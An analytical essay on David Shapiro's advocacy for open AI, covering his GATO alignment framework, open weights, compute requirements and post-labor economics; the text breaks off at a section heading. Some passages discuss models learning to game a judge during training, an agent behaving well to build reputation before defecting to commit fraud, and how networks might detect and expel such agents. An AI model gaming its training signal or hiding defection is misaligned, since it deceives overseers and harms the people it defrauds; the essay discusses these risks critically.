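# David Shapiro's case for open-source AI and open model weights

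## Who is David Shapiro, and what kind of openness does he support?

David Shapiro is an American writer and YouTuber who covers artificial intelligence (AI) and how it may affect work and politics. He favours open, decentralized development of AI over control by a few companies, and has made that case since 2023 in videos, a Substack newsletter and a volunteer project on AI safety. But "open" can mean different things in AI, since a company can release a model's training data without releasing the model, or the reverse. Shapiro has spoken plainly about some of these choices, but he has said little about whether developers should let anyone download their most capable models, the question that divided the AI industry in the summer of 2026.

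### An engineer turned commentator

Shapiro came to AI from corporate IT. In a self-description that the research blog beSpacific reproduced beside one of his videos, he writes that he has tinkered with AI on and off since 2009, used to work on large-scale infrastructure, virtualization and automation, and quit his day job in early 2023 to do AI full time. He had also written three books on cognitive architectures, which are designs for building a language model into a larger system with parts such as memory and planning. He sells the books as paperbacks and gives them away on the code-sharing site GitHub.

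The turning point for Shapiro was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. On The Jim Rutt Show's *David Shapiro on Post-Labor Economics*, a podcast interview from the second half of 2025, he recalled deciding very quickly that this was the future. At the time he also believed, naively as he now sees it, that AI would kill everyone unless enough capable people worked to prevent it. So he started fine-tuning GPT-2 and then GPT-3, training the existing models further on chosen examples to change how they behaved. This gave him early experience of both sides of the later argument over openness, because OpenAI let anyone download GPT-2 but kept GPT-3 on its own servers and charged for access.

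David Shapiro became known through YouTube. The Futurati Podcast's *Could heuristic imperatives solve the AI alignment problem?* introduced him as a former engineer who had become prominent through tutorials, and another podcast, Humanity Unchained, interviewed him about his book *Benevolent by Design*. He also writes a newsletter. The directory Reletter's *David Shapiro’s Substack* lists 306 issues and hundreds of paid subscribers. His topics there range from artificial intelligence to psychedelics, and one of the busiest is "post-labor economics", his account of how income and power could be distributed once machines do most paid work.

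Shapiro's early research dealt with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue goals that people can live with. Its main result was three goals that he calls the heuristic imperatives: to reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding throughout the universe. He wants developers to train models on these goals directly, through what he calls reinforcement learning with heuristic imperatives. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good behaviour, and in 2023 leading labs based those rewards largely on human ratings. In a 2023 video quoted in the blog post *Shapiro's GATO, a rare attempt at community action to Align AI*, he objected that human feedback teaches a model what people want, which often differs from what they need. He intends the three imperatives to cover what all life needs.

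### What "open" can mean

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else reaches the model through an app or a paid interface. The Substack essay *Open House* explains that the company can then change the model, restrict its output, raise the price or shut it off, and that the customer has little recourse. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

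Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, went from closed to open-weight within a fortnight. Moonshot launched it as an online service in mid-July 2026, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that developers could not yet inspect it, modify it or run it themselves. Three days after the launch Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had outrun its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Then, on July 27, it released the weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. From that day any organization with enough hardware could run K3 whether or not Moonshot had room for another customer. (Few organizations have that hardware, which is a real limit on what a download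 is worth.)

In the strict sense, open-source AI requires the developer to release the weights, the code and information about the training data under a licence that lets others study, change and share the system. People often use the term loosely for any open-weight model. The licence is one difference between the two. When Moonshot released K2, K3's predecessor, in July 2025, it added a condition, which Willison quotes, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

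Another kind of openness is open training data, where a developer publishes the examples from which a model learned or could learn. In 2023, Shapiro and his community published the Global Alignment Taxonomy Omnibus (GATO), a seven-layer plan for AI alignment. Its first layer calls for open datasets built around the heuristic imperatives. Anyone could use such a dataset to train or test their own model, but it would not give them access to other developers' models.

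Another kind of openness covers code and methods. A small example is *gato-toolkit*, a free program inspired by GATO that generates scenarios, prompts a model to respond to them, and compares possible actions to find the one that best fits the heuristic imperatives. K3 is a much bigger example. The newsletter Latent Space (2026) reported that Moonshot published a technical report and supporting infrastructure along with the weights.

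A lab can also be transparent about its work without releasing it. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it published a document describing the dangers it had tested for and what it had done about them. But it kept the weights private and declined to disclose the model's size or how it had assembled the training data.

Decentralized control concerns who makes the decisions. GATO's community proposes, for example, that decentralized autonomous organizations manage AI systems. Members of these groups make decisions together under rules recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Open weights alone do not decentralize control. Thousands of people may now run K3, but Moonshot alone decided how to train it and when to release it.

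### What he endorses and what he only implies

Shapiro most clearly supports open data and open methods. GATO's first layer has an entry on open-source datasets and another, headed "Fighting Against Closed-Source Initiatives", in which the community complains that closed projects often act as black boxes and lack transparency. Shapiro did not sign this text, so it is better evidence of the programme he launched than of his exact views. But it is consistent with his own words and habits. In the launch video he invited people of every opinion about AI risk to take part in a "decentralised, distributed, and open source manner", and he gives his books away. The phrase from the video describes how people could join the project and doesn't address what OpenAI or Google should do with their weights.

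He endorses decentralized control just as openly. One of GATO's stated aims is to stop any single entity from dominating AI, and the project's home page, GATO's *AI Coordination Strategy*, describes its mission as a "fully decentralized and federated" method for solving alignment. Under his own name, Shapiro published an essay in October 2024 titled "Nebula Protocol: How Decentralization Might Solve Everything", according to the newsletter index Personal Learnings' *David Shapiro*. On transparency, GATO complains about black boxes, and the title of Shapiro's February 2025 essay presents "Acceleration and Transparency" as the best strategy for AI safety and American dominance.

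Shapiro's support for open weights, by contrast, has to be inferred. The same GATO entry praises open-source development for letting the wider community scrutinize, validate and improve "the models and techniques being used". Improving a model is hard without its weights, so the passage leans towards releasing them. But in the framework, the community asks people to share data, tests, papers and methods, and never asks a lab to publish the weights of a finished model.

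The most direct comments come from a video about DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. The video survives as GoTranscript's *AI Advancements and Market Dynamics in Tech (Full Transcript)*. The transcript identifies the speaker only as "Dave", but he is very probably Shapiro, because he says the world is heading for "cognitive hyperabundance", a term Shapiro used on The Jim Rutt Show and, spelled slightly differently, in the title of an essay that same January. He says OpenAI has "no moat", meaning that nothing stops rivals from copying its work. He expects businesses to switch freely between paid models and free ones such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama, which he calls open source in the loose sense, and he welcomes the low prices and wide access that would follow.

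The speaker adds that none of this means everything should be "open source and free forever", because some competition remains. He is glad that open-weight models exist and thinks they will spread, but he does not argue that labs have a duty to release their weights, or that governments should protect those that do. If he is Shapiro, this is about as far as Shapiro's documented support for open weights goes, and if he is someone else, Shapiro's documented support is even more limited.

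### From GATO to accelerationism

When Shapiro launched GATO in 2023, he presented it as an alternative to moratoriums on AI development. He said language models were spreading "like locusts" and nobody could stop them, so he proposed working to make them safe. His examples included BERT and Vicuna, which anyone could download, and GPT-4, which nobody outside OpenAI could, and he drew no distinction between them. At this stage he treated the spread of models as a fact to plan around, and he still saw people who feared that AI would kill everyone as possible allies.

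That tolerance did not last. On August 19, 2024, he published "The Case for Accelerationism". Accelerationism here is the view that AI development should go faster. Within a month he also published "The Shills and Charlatans of AI Safety" and "Deconstructing Doomer Arguments, One By One". "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Between those two essays he published "If, When, and How to Pause AI", whose title suggests he thought a pause was at least worth discussing.

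Shapiro's tone changed more than his reasoning. He has believed since the GATO launch that nobody can stop AI. In the DeepSeek video, the speaker recalls the Ottoman Empire's long ban on the printing press and concludes that any nation or company that resists such technologies will eventually cease to exist. On The Jim Rutt Show, Shapiro used game theory to argue that America, China and Russia innovate by default because each knows that if it holds back, someone else will not. For someone who thinks this way, it is a fairly short step from "we cannot stop it" to "we should speed it up."

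Shapiro's accelerationism is a position on how fast AI should develop, not on who should hold the resulting models, so it does not imply support for open weights. A company can develop AI quickly while keeping every model on its own servers, and several do.

By April 2025 he was writing about the AI safety movement as an outsider. On April 6 he published "Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence - Why the AI Safety Doomers are Still Lost", and a day later a reply to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. Later that year he told Rutt that he had left the field because it had filled up with people who, in his opinion, had no relevant education or experience, and because universities, governments and the leading labs were by then taking the subject seriously enough that he had nothing more to contribute. Neither reason concerned whether models should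 be open or closed. He spent about a year looking for a new subject and settled on post-labor economics because audiences kept asking him what AI would do to their jobs.

Shapiro's tone about decentralizing technology did change with the new subject. GATO had relied heavily on blockchains. In the Rutt interview, he still expected AI and blockchain to help build a better society, but he warned against the Silicon Valley habit of wanting to use them to reinvent society from scratch, because attempts to rewrite a whole social order have tended to kill millions of people.

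Judging by their titles, his 2026 essays are mostly about jobs, ownership and power. In January he published "Technofeudalism is the Default Trajectory". Technofeudalism is a society in which the few owners of automated systems hold most of the wealth and power and everyone else depends on them. He criticized Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in two essays, and in June he discussed Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership of half of the big AI companies. None of the 2026 titles that Personal Learnings lists under AI, economics and decentralization contain the words "open source" or "open weights", though he may well discuss them in the essays themselves.

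He had an obvious occasion to do so in the summer of 2026. In late July, as Moonshot released K3's weights, almost every big name in AI signed public letters about open weights and American leadership (Willison, 2026). OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not, according to Latent Space (2026). The dispute involved concerns close to Shapiro's own. In August, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggested that open weights might make the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", and weighed this against the loss of any gatekeeper who could keep AI out of the hands of criminals. Web searches found no statement by Shapiro on the letters, K3 or the wider dispute. His most recent essay in the Personal Learnings index is dated June 7, several weeks before the dispute began, so he may have taken a side since.

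## How does his GATO framework connect open development to AI alignment?

Shapiro first argued for openness as a way to make AI safe. Since he thought nobody could stop language models from spreading, he meant GATO to ensure that the models that spread were good ones. It has seven layers, each broader than the last. (In the launch video, quoted in *Shapiro's GATO, a rare attempt at community action to Align AI*, he compares it to a seven-layer burrito.)

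1. Model alignment: developers train individual models on the heuristic imperatives.
2. Autonomous systems: they build the software around each model so that it checks and corrects its own behaviour.
3. Decentralized networks: aligned systems join together and act against misaligned ones.
4. Corporate adoption: companies take up GATO to reduce legal risk and improve their reputation.
5. National regulation: governments reward the use of the imperatives, or require it.
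6. International treaty: states pay for a joint research body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.
7. Global consensus: supporters win over the public through schools, the media and grassroots groups.

Open development matters most in Layers 1 and 3.

### Layer 1: free training material

For Layer 1, the GATO community wants to publish datasets, tests and papers that let any developer use reinforcement learning with heuristic imperatives (RLHI). RLHI would replace human ratings with the three imperatives. For example, a model advising a town whose only factory is poisoning the river might propose closing the factory overnight or paying for filters. A judge would score each proposal by its likely effect on suffering, prosperity and understanding, and training would make high-scoring answers more common. The framework doesn't specify who the judge is or how to trade one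 imperative off against another, which is a large gap because most of the ethical judgement happens in the scoring.

The community hopes that enough varied examples will produce "axiomatic alignment", in which a model treats the imperatives as basic truths and keeps to them as it continues to learn. It also expects variety to reduce mesa-optimization, where training produces a model with its own internal goal, one that happened to earn good scores. Variety should expose some of these models, but a model that has learned to get high scores from the judge may well get them in new scenarios too.

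Openness is supposed to help because anyone can inspect and correct a public dataset, and because free material spreads. The community calls this spread "implicit dissemination": each product built on an aligned model makes the imperatives more familiar, which encourages others to adopt them. This is how Layer 1 counters closed-source projects.

A closed lab could train a model on GATO's datasets and publish nothing, so outsiders could prompt the model but not examine its internals. Few small developers can afford to train a capable model from scratch, so to use the datasets, most need either someone else's open weights or a company willing to retrain its closed model for them. Layer 1 therefore works much better when open-weight models are available, although the GATO community doesn't draw that conclusion.

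### Layer 3: strength in numbers

The third layer deals with AI systems that turn out badly anyway. The community's first tool is the blockchain, whose computers use a consensus mechanism to agree on which entries are valid without trusting any one member. GATO's community wants to build the heuristic imperatives into that mechanism. Presumably, the network would then accept an AI's action only if enough members judged that it fitted the imperatives. Decentralized autonomous organizations would manage the AI systems. Federated systems, which different parties run separately under shared rules, would let people and AIs cooperate without a central owner. Aligned systems could then "band together to exclude or shut down" misaligned ones.

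Blockchains are good at checking things that have a definite answer, such as whether a payment is valid, because every honest computer that checks gets the same result. They are less suited to questions like whether closing a factory reduces suffering, because honest judges can disagree about the answer.

*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025), which is by other researchers and separate from GATO, describes a way to settle disputes over work done by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. Someone publishes a task with its rules, aim and data. An agent locks up a deposit and submits a result, which stands unless another agent challenges it within a set period. If there is a challenge, the network decides who is right. An agent that was wrong loses its deposit, and a correct challenger earns a reward.

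Such a scheme depends on the size of the deposit and the chance of catching cheats. If an agent gains G by cheating unnoticed, loses a deposit B if caught, and gets caught with probability p, then it loses on average by cheating only if pB is greater than (1 − p)G. If the network catches half of all cheats, the deposit has to be larger than the gain. If it catches one in ten, the deposit has to be more than nine times the gain, and honest agents have to put up that money too.

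### From blockchains to access control

Shapiro kept returning to networks after 2023. Personal Learnings lists "Billions of Agents" on September 26, 2024, and his decentralization essay "Nebula Protocol" five weeks later. The titles suggest that he was thinking about how to coordinate large numbers of AI systems, but they don't show how much the details had changed since GATO.

The next clear account of the plan is an essay and video he published on February 1, 2026, about Moltbook, which Fortune (2026) described as Reddit for AI agents. Most of the site's activity came from OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the software engineer Peter Steinberger, and the agents checked in every few hours and decided for themselves whether to post, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #68*. Video Highlight's *Moltbook*, a set of machine-made notes on the video, is a reasonable guide to its outline,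 though not to Shapiro's exact words. In the notes, he presents GATO as three levels of alignment: model, agent and network. The notes don't include the corporate, national and treaty layers.

The contents of the levels had also changed. In 2023 Shapiro wanted RLHI to replace training on human feedback. In the 2026 notes, the model level consists of human feedback and "constitutional AI", which trains a model on a written set of principles. The imperatives now belong mainly to the agent level, where a developer can add them as a document to a program such as OpenClaw. A separate supervisory module called "ethos" checks instructions and actions against the agent's values.

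Shapiro made this shift because an agent can switch between models. A router can send each request to whichever model is available or cheap, so an agent might use a well-aligned model for one request and a poorly aligned one for the next. According to the notes, he calls solving alignment at the model level "literally impossible." That seems right about agents, and it makes Layer 1's datasets much less important than they were in 2023.

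Others have reached similar conclusions about networks. Tech Policy Press' *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* argues that interactions between agents can cause harm even when no single model breaks a rule. Anthropic has warned that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to bad outcomes. The Substack writer elsiejang1, in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, traces part of this thinking to Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to arrive as many specialized services. Drexler thought such a world would be easier to govern than one with a single dominant AI, but he also warned that linked services could develop risky behaviour that nobody intended.

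At the network level, Shapiro now relies mostly on ordinary IT security. Each agent proves its identity and gets only the permissions its job requires. It builds a reputation through its record on a site like GitHub, and loses its access if it misbehaves. He wants a Nash equilibrium, where no participant can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. His example is a solar cooperative, Acme Solar Corp, whose 10,000 members run agents on their phones. The agents research land purchases, log proposals and objections in a shared repository, and vote. A blockchain would make the records more transparent, but according to Video Highlight, he thinks a GitHub repository is enough to start.

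### A developer removes the imperatives

Layer 1 can do little to prevent a developer from downloading an open-weight model trained on the imperatives and retraining it without them to write more persuasive scams. Axiomatic alignment is supposed to stop a model from drifting as it learns, but this developer can deliberately choose examples that reward behaviour contrary to the imperatives. A customer choosing between the two versions could still use GATO's open tests to run the same scenarios on both, but the tests wouldn't help people who receive the scams.

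Layer 3 could do more if the developer needs something from the network. If the altered agent applies to join Acme Solar, the cooperative can demand credentials, limit what the agent may do and expel it. The cooperative has no such power if the developer runs the model at home and uses it to send emails. Members of a blockchain can refuse to record a transaction, but they can't switch off a computer they don't control, so a hosting company or the police would have to shut the model down.

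Even inside the network, the aligned systems need more than a majority. Shapiro uses the Byzantine generals problem, in which generals must agree on a plan while traitors among them send false messages. Computer scientists proved in the early 1980s that, with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of all the generals. The count must also include only independent participants, because one developer can open a thousand accounts. The notes on Shapiro's video also mention this weakness of reputation systems.

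Computing power matters for the same reason. A data centre can run far more copies of a model than a cooperative's phones can. Open weights help the defenders somewhat, because everyone else can download the original too, so the altered copy starts out no more capable than theirs. But that advantage disappears if the attacker has a much stronger closed model, or if attack is easier than defence. An AI that disregards collateral damage can also use tactics that an aligned one would avoid.

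The network then has to detect the defector. The altered agent could behave well for months to build a good reputation, or use the original model for routine work and the retrained one for fraud. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding work on this kind of problem. Its *Scaling Trust programme thesis* proposes building trust infrastructure for agents with new cryptography and secure hardware, which suggests that much of what Layer 3 needs did not exist when GATO's community proposed the layer.

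### What the community built

The most concrete product is *gato-toolkit*, which its developers warn is entirely experimental and may change without notice. It can generate scenarios and compare possible actions, and it can prompt a model to assess an action in light of its consequences or break a plan into smaller tasks. All the judgments come from the model. The project page includes no test results. According to Video Highlight's notes, Shapiro's "ethos" module passed stress tests and won a hackathon, but the notes include no figures.

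The community has published ideas and some software, but these include no experiment showing that a model trained with RLHI behaves better than one trained in the usual way. The GATO framework also doesn't describe a working network in which aligned systems caught and excluded a bad one. Both would be worth testing, and work on the first could start without a large lab, using a small open-weight model and a public dataset.

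### Objections, and Shapiro's best reply

The toolkit relies on the model's own judgement, so it faces a basic objection to the heuristic imperatives, which is that a model can understand ethics without caring about it. A model can correctly pick the action that reduces suffering and still pursue some other goal when it acts, just as a con artist can know what honesty requires and still lie. Critics mostly accept that models understand ethics, and a test in which the model rates actions measures only that understanding.

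Two supporters, Scheibling and Rostcheck, consider the imperatives the best alignment system currently known. In an incomplete draft, they point out that Shapiro wrote "increase" and "reduce" instead of telling an AI to maximize one thing, which could lead it to sacrifice everything else. They also like having three goals in tension, because the model has to reject a plan that serves one goal at the others' expense. These are good reasons to prefer Shapiro's wording to a single goal, but they don't show that training would make a model care about any of the three.

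GATO's political layers raise a different problem. *Shapiro's GATO, a rare attempt at community action to Align AI*, written by someone who has worked on policy at local, national and international level, finds the plan shakier as it moves through the layers and cites the repeated failures of UN climate conferences. It still calls GATO the best set of proposals its writer had come across. GATO's community lists reasons why a country might want safe AI, such as growth and national security, but those are also reasons to race ahead of other countries. GATO doesn't explain what would persuade a government to sign a treaty when it suspects that its rivals will cheat. CERN is also an odd model for an AI treaty, because it lets countries share the cost of research they all want, whereas the treaty would have to stop countries from doing things they want to do.

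The treaty and mandates are also in tension with decentralization. Layer 5 includes laws that "mandate adherence to GATO principles", including RLHI. The developer who removed the imperatives would be breaking such a law, and a government serious about enforcement would want to know who had downloaded the weights and what they had done with them. The easiest way to find out is to restrict downloads. Layer 6 softens the conflict a little, since the treaty body would publish its research freely, but its governing council would still set policy centrally.

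Shapiro's best reply came three weeks after the Moltbook essay, in *The "Domestication Hypothesis" of Artificial Intelligence*, and it largely does without the political layers. He compares AI to the wolves that became dogs. People kept the animals that were useful and friendly, and over thousands of years this changed the animals without anyone planning it. He argues that users, companies, armies and governments likewise keep the AI models that serve them and drop the rest. He expects thousands of model generations before any superintelligence, so models will have been shaped to serve people long before they could escape control. He also argues that no single system could take over, because thousands of competing lineages would check one another. This process needs no treaty, and it partly answers the objection about caring, since selection shapes a model's dispositions as well as its knowledge.

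But it fits poorly with the rest of his programme. In 2023 he rejected human feedback because what people want differs from what they need, and markets select for what people want. Early in February he was promoting a module that would act as an agent's prefrontal cortex and hold it to written values, but later that month he wrote, "You do not write a constitution for your prefrontal cortex."

The theory also does not protect against the developer with the scam model. Shapiro writes that open-source forks, altered versions of existing models, "fill every gap the moment one appears", and he counts this as a strength because variety prevents any one model from dominating. But demand for a model that will help with fraud is also a gap. The developer who fills it selects for usefulness, as other users do, and the resulting model may obey its owner perfectly.

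## Would open models keep power from concentrating in a few AI companies?

Even AI systems that obey their owners perfectly offer little reassurance to everyone else if only a few companies own them. Shapiro's post-labor economics is largely about this problem. He wants to solve it by spreading ownership of the automated economy as widely as possible, and open models are only a small part of that plan.

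### From automation to technofeudalism

In *Post-Labor Economics Explained in 8 Minutes*, Shapiro (2026) argues that once machines do a job better, faster, cheaper and more safely than people, it makes no economic sense to pay people to do it. He expects this to happen eventually for every economically valuable task. Some paid jobs would survive because customers prefer a human, as they may with athletes and baristas, or because the law requires a person who can be sued or jailed.

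Shapiro thinks losing leverage over the state would be worse for people than losing wages. The state needs people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they can demand protection and prosperity in return. He calls this "double bilateral dependence". If robots do the work and fight the wars, ordinary people have nothing left to withhold. He warns that states that didn't need their people have turned to "gulags and pogroms and purges".

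Those examples don't quite fit. The Soviet Gulag was a system of forced labor, and the state wanted the work. Shapiro's own essay *You're not ready for how AI will refactor society* describes Chinese peasants who died in large numbers building canals and walls for their rulers. Being needed did not protect the prisoners or the peasants, because they could not refuse to work. The essay more accurately describes what workers now stand to lose as a "collective veto" over production.

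In that essay, from May 2026, he considers technofeudalism "all but guaranteed". In January he had called it only the "default trajectory" in an essay's title, and in its subtitle on his Substack's *Post-Labor Economics* page he urged people to "evolve and ascend the tree of organizational complexity". By May he saw three forces pushing toward technofeudalism: rivalry between America and China, trillions of dollars of investment in AI infrastructure, and the tendency of businesses, households and governments to buy whatever is cheaper. In the darkest version, the owners automate everything from mines to armed guards and wall themselves off from everyone else.

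The three forces are good reasons to expect more automation, but they don't determine who will own the machines. Shapiro cites Norway and Alaska, which both put oil money into public funds, as models. He must believe that politics can still influence who owns the machines, or he would have no reason to propose a remedy.

### Why he turns to shared ownership

Household income comes from wages, government transfers and returns on capital. If wages shrink, the other two have to grow. In *Who Owns the Automated Future?*, a 2026 interview with a group called the Fourth Founding Project, Shapiro supports a permanent universal basic income but doesn't want people to live mainly on it, because the government can "turn the tap off" and people who don't work for a living can't threaten to strike.

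So he wants every household to hold voting shares in data centres, chip manufacturers, robotics companies and the power grid. "If you own a data center, you have control over the power switch", he told the group. Companies could start by giving a public wealth fund one percent of their shares each year for ten years, in place of some of their taxes. He would also add investment accounts for children and make it easier for employees to buy out a retiring owner. A constitutional guarantee would stop politicians from raiding the fund.

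In his 2024 newsletter *Post-AGI Economics II*, Shapiro was already arguing that people should collectively own data centres and power plants, among other things, with blockchains to keep the records. His 2026 plan relies much more on ordinary shares and trusts, which courts already enforce.

Shapiro suggests capping the public fund's stake in a company at perhaps five to ten percent, to avoid a takeover. A ten percent stake would earn dividends and give the fund some influence, but not control of the company. For that, employees and households would need large stakes of their own, and they would have to vote together. Shapiro also thinks the state should cast some of the fund's votes on the public's behalf, which would give back to the government some of the power he wants to move to households.

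He makes this whole case without mentioning open models.

### Where open models come in

Shapiro's *The Bear Case for OpenAI* (2025) assesses whether the company is a good investment. He thinks it isn't, largely because free models have turned its main product into a commodity. He compares OpenAI to a company selling bottled water when the tap water is just as good. Businesses that once paid OpenAI for access can run comparable models on their own machines for much less, keep their data private and adapt the model to their needs.

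Prices give this some support. In March 2026, *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) compared Qwen 3.5-35B, an open model from China's Alibaba, with Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two performed about equally on some benchmarks, but a million tokens (word fragments) of input cost $0.10 on Qwen and $3.00 on Claude.

Anthropic could still charge $3.00, so some customers evidently thought its model was worth the higher price. Suppose the open model costs c to run, the closed one is worth v more to a customer, and switching would cost them s. The closed supplier can then charge up to c + v + s before the customer is better off switching. A good open model lowers v, and software that works with either model lowers s. Friedman, in *Closed Source vs Open Source AI*, describes a "good enough" line below which open and closed models are interchangeable, so v is close to zero for those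 tasks. The line keeps rising. Closed models still have an advantage on the hardest tasks, where v is large and the supplier can charge a lot.

Besides protecting customers from high prices, open weights protect them from being cut off by a supplier. Google cut off the advertising income from Shapiro's YouTube channel, which was more than a quarter of his earnings, and he had to appeal through a largely automated process. He offers this as evidence that technofeudalism has arguably already begun. A business that relies on a closed model runs a similar risk, while one with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer decides.

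Copying YouTube's software, though, would not have helped Shapiro much, because Google would still have had the viewers and the advertisers. AI models have so far been easier to leave than YouTube. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans finds no network effect at OpenAI, meaning ChatGPT doesn't become more useful to each person as more people join. Leaving could become harder if assistants build up years of a user's files and habits, which a download of the weights would not include.

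### What it takes to run one

*The Bear Case for OpenAI* compares big AI data centres to nuclear power stations, and small models on phones and laptops to rooftop solar panels. The comparison works for small models, but the largest open models still need something closer to a big data centre.

A model's weights have to fit in memory for it to run at a useful speed. Developers often compress them to 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. At that size, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes. Large models usually run on accelerators, specialized chips that often have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and K3 would need at least 18 of those.

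| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-35B | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | About 343 GB | 5 accelerators of 80 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 accelerators of 80 GB |

Real downloads are often bigger. K3's download is 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to 20 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Willison (2025) listed DeepSeek-V3.2 at 690 gigabytes, about 8 bits per parameter. Running a model also takes memory for the text it is processing. Newer accelerators hold more than 80 gigabytes, so K3 would need fewer of them, but it would still be far beyond a household's budget.

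Someone with a good laptop can therefore own a useful model, and nobody can take it away or read what they type into it. People who want K3 will usually have to rent access to it. They still have more choice than customers of a closed model, because any company with enough chips can offer K3 and customers can move between hosts. But they still depend on the companies that own the chips.

### Who owns the chips and decides what to release

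In *Techno-Feudalism and the Neo-Bourgeoises* (2026), Shapiro makes the strongest case he can that AI will end capitalism, then grants critics of that claim an important point. Training the most capable models takes thousands of processors joined by very fast connections, which "favors centralized capital over decentralized crowds". As a remedy, he proposes that the state take stakes in energy and computing power and pay citizens a dividend from the income.

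*The Bear Case for OpenAI* also ends with other large companies in charge. Shapiro expects the profits from AI to go to whoever owns the hardware and distribution channels. Apple and Google control phones, and Microsoft controls office software. If he is right, much of the power that open models take from OpenAI would go to companies that are already bigger. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi points out that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has good commercial reasons to promote open models. It benefits when many developers train and run AI and none of them is strong enough to design its own chips.

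In 2025 the legal scholar David Atkinson argued in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open generative AI does not break up the industry's oligopolies. The concentrated ownership of chips and distribution supports that view. But an oligopoly can survive and still have less power over its customers, and the gap between $0.10 and $3.00 matters to them. Open models do more to limit what the big companies can charge than to reduce how much they own.

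The supply of open models also depends on a fairly small number of companies. By early December 2026 there were several strong ones to choose from:

- Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. A month later it led the open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*
- The French company Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in late October, according to The Next Web.
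- Amazon released Ergo on December 1. The Rundown AI reported that it passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost.

The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, and how much that matters depends on the job. By Amazon's figures, Ergo would fail 20 more of every 100 coding tasks than Opus 5.5 but cost 90% less. Ergo would be the better buy unless each extra failure cost the customer more than 4.5 times the price of Opus per task. A company that can test code automatically might accept the extra failures, but a hospital probably wouldn't.

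Any of these companies can keep its next model closed. OpenAI did so after GPT-2, and in November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. People who downloaded an earlier Qwen can keep using it, but it will fall further behind newer models each year.

Governments can cut the supply too. Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, depends on computing power that Washington can help to shut off. Chinese labs have used Nvidia's chips by renting time in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more,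 if it loses this access entirely.

Shapiro says OpenAI could still win in one case, which he calls the "AGI lottery ticket". If the company reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else, he writes, normal economic analysis would no longer apply to it. He sees no evidence that OpenAI is closer to AGI than its rivals. But open models would help least if one company did get there first, because a lead of a few months might be enough for it to pull far ahead, and a free copy of last year's model wouldn't stop it.

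### Cheap models don't replace the strike

Even plentiful open models would do little to address Shapiro's main worry, because they can make people less dependent on AI companies without making companies or governments more dependent on people. A clerk can do many useful things with Qwen on a laptop but can't stop a bank from automating the clerk's job, and the bank may be using Qwen as well. By Shapiro's own reasoning, cheap open models should speed up the loss of workers' veto, since he expects employers to choose whichever option is cheaper.

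He comes closest to connecting the two subjects in *Post-Labor Economics Explained in 8 Minutes*, where he writes, "If the robots and AIs are democratized, leverage favors us". "Democratized" could mean that everyone can download the models or that everyone owns a share of the machines. In his next line, he names "ownership and coordination" as the source of leverage, so he seems to mean the second.

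Some of the leverage he describes depends on AI staying concentrated in a few large data centres. In *Who Owns the Automated Future?*, he praises state and local officials who block new data centres until the companies offer better terms, and he wants to tax the finished buildings partly because nobody can move them. If AI shifts to phones and laptops, as his solar comparison predicts, officials will have less to block and less to tax. Training would probably stay in large data centres for longer, so officials could keep some leverage for a while, but he doesn't discuss the trade-off.

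Open weights would be most useful to Shapiro's plan once people owned some of the hardware. A city with its own data centre could run K3.1 Pro there on whatever terms its voters chose. Without open weights, the city would have to train its own model, which few cities could afford, or license one from a company. That company would still control the model and could later raise the price or withdraw it.

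## Do transparency and broad access make AI safer, given the risk of misuse?

A city that runs K3.1 Pro in its own data centre can ignore any rules Moonshot sets, and so can a ransomware gang with the same hardware. Shapiro has written a good deal about AI risk but very little about this trade-off between users' independence and misuse. His February 2025 essay is titled "Game Theory Optimal Strategy for AI Safety and Dominance: Acceleration and Transparency", but a lab could pursue both acceleration and transparency without releasing its weights.

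### Racing in the open

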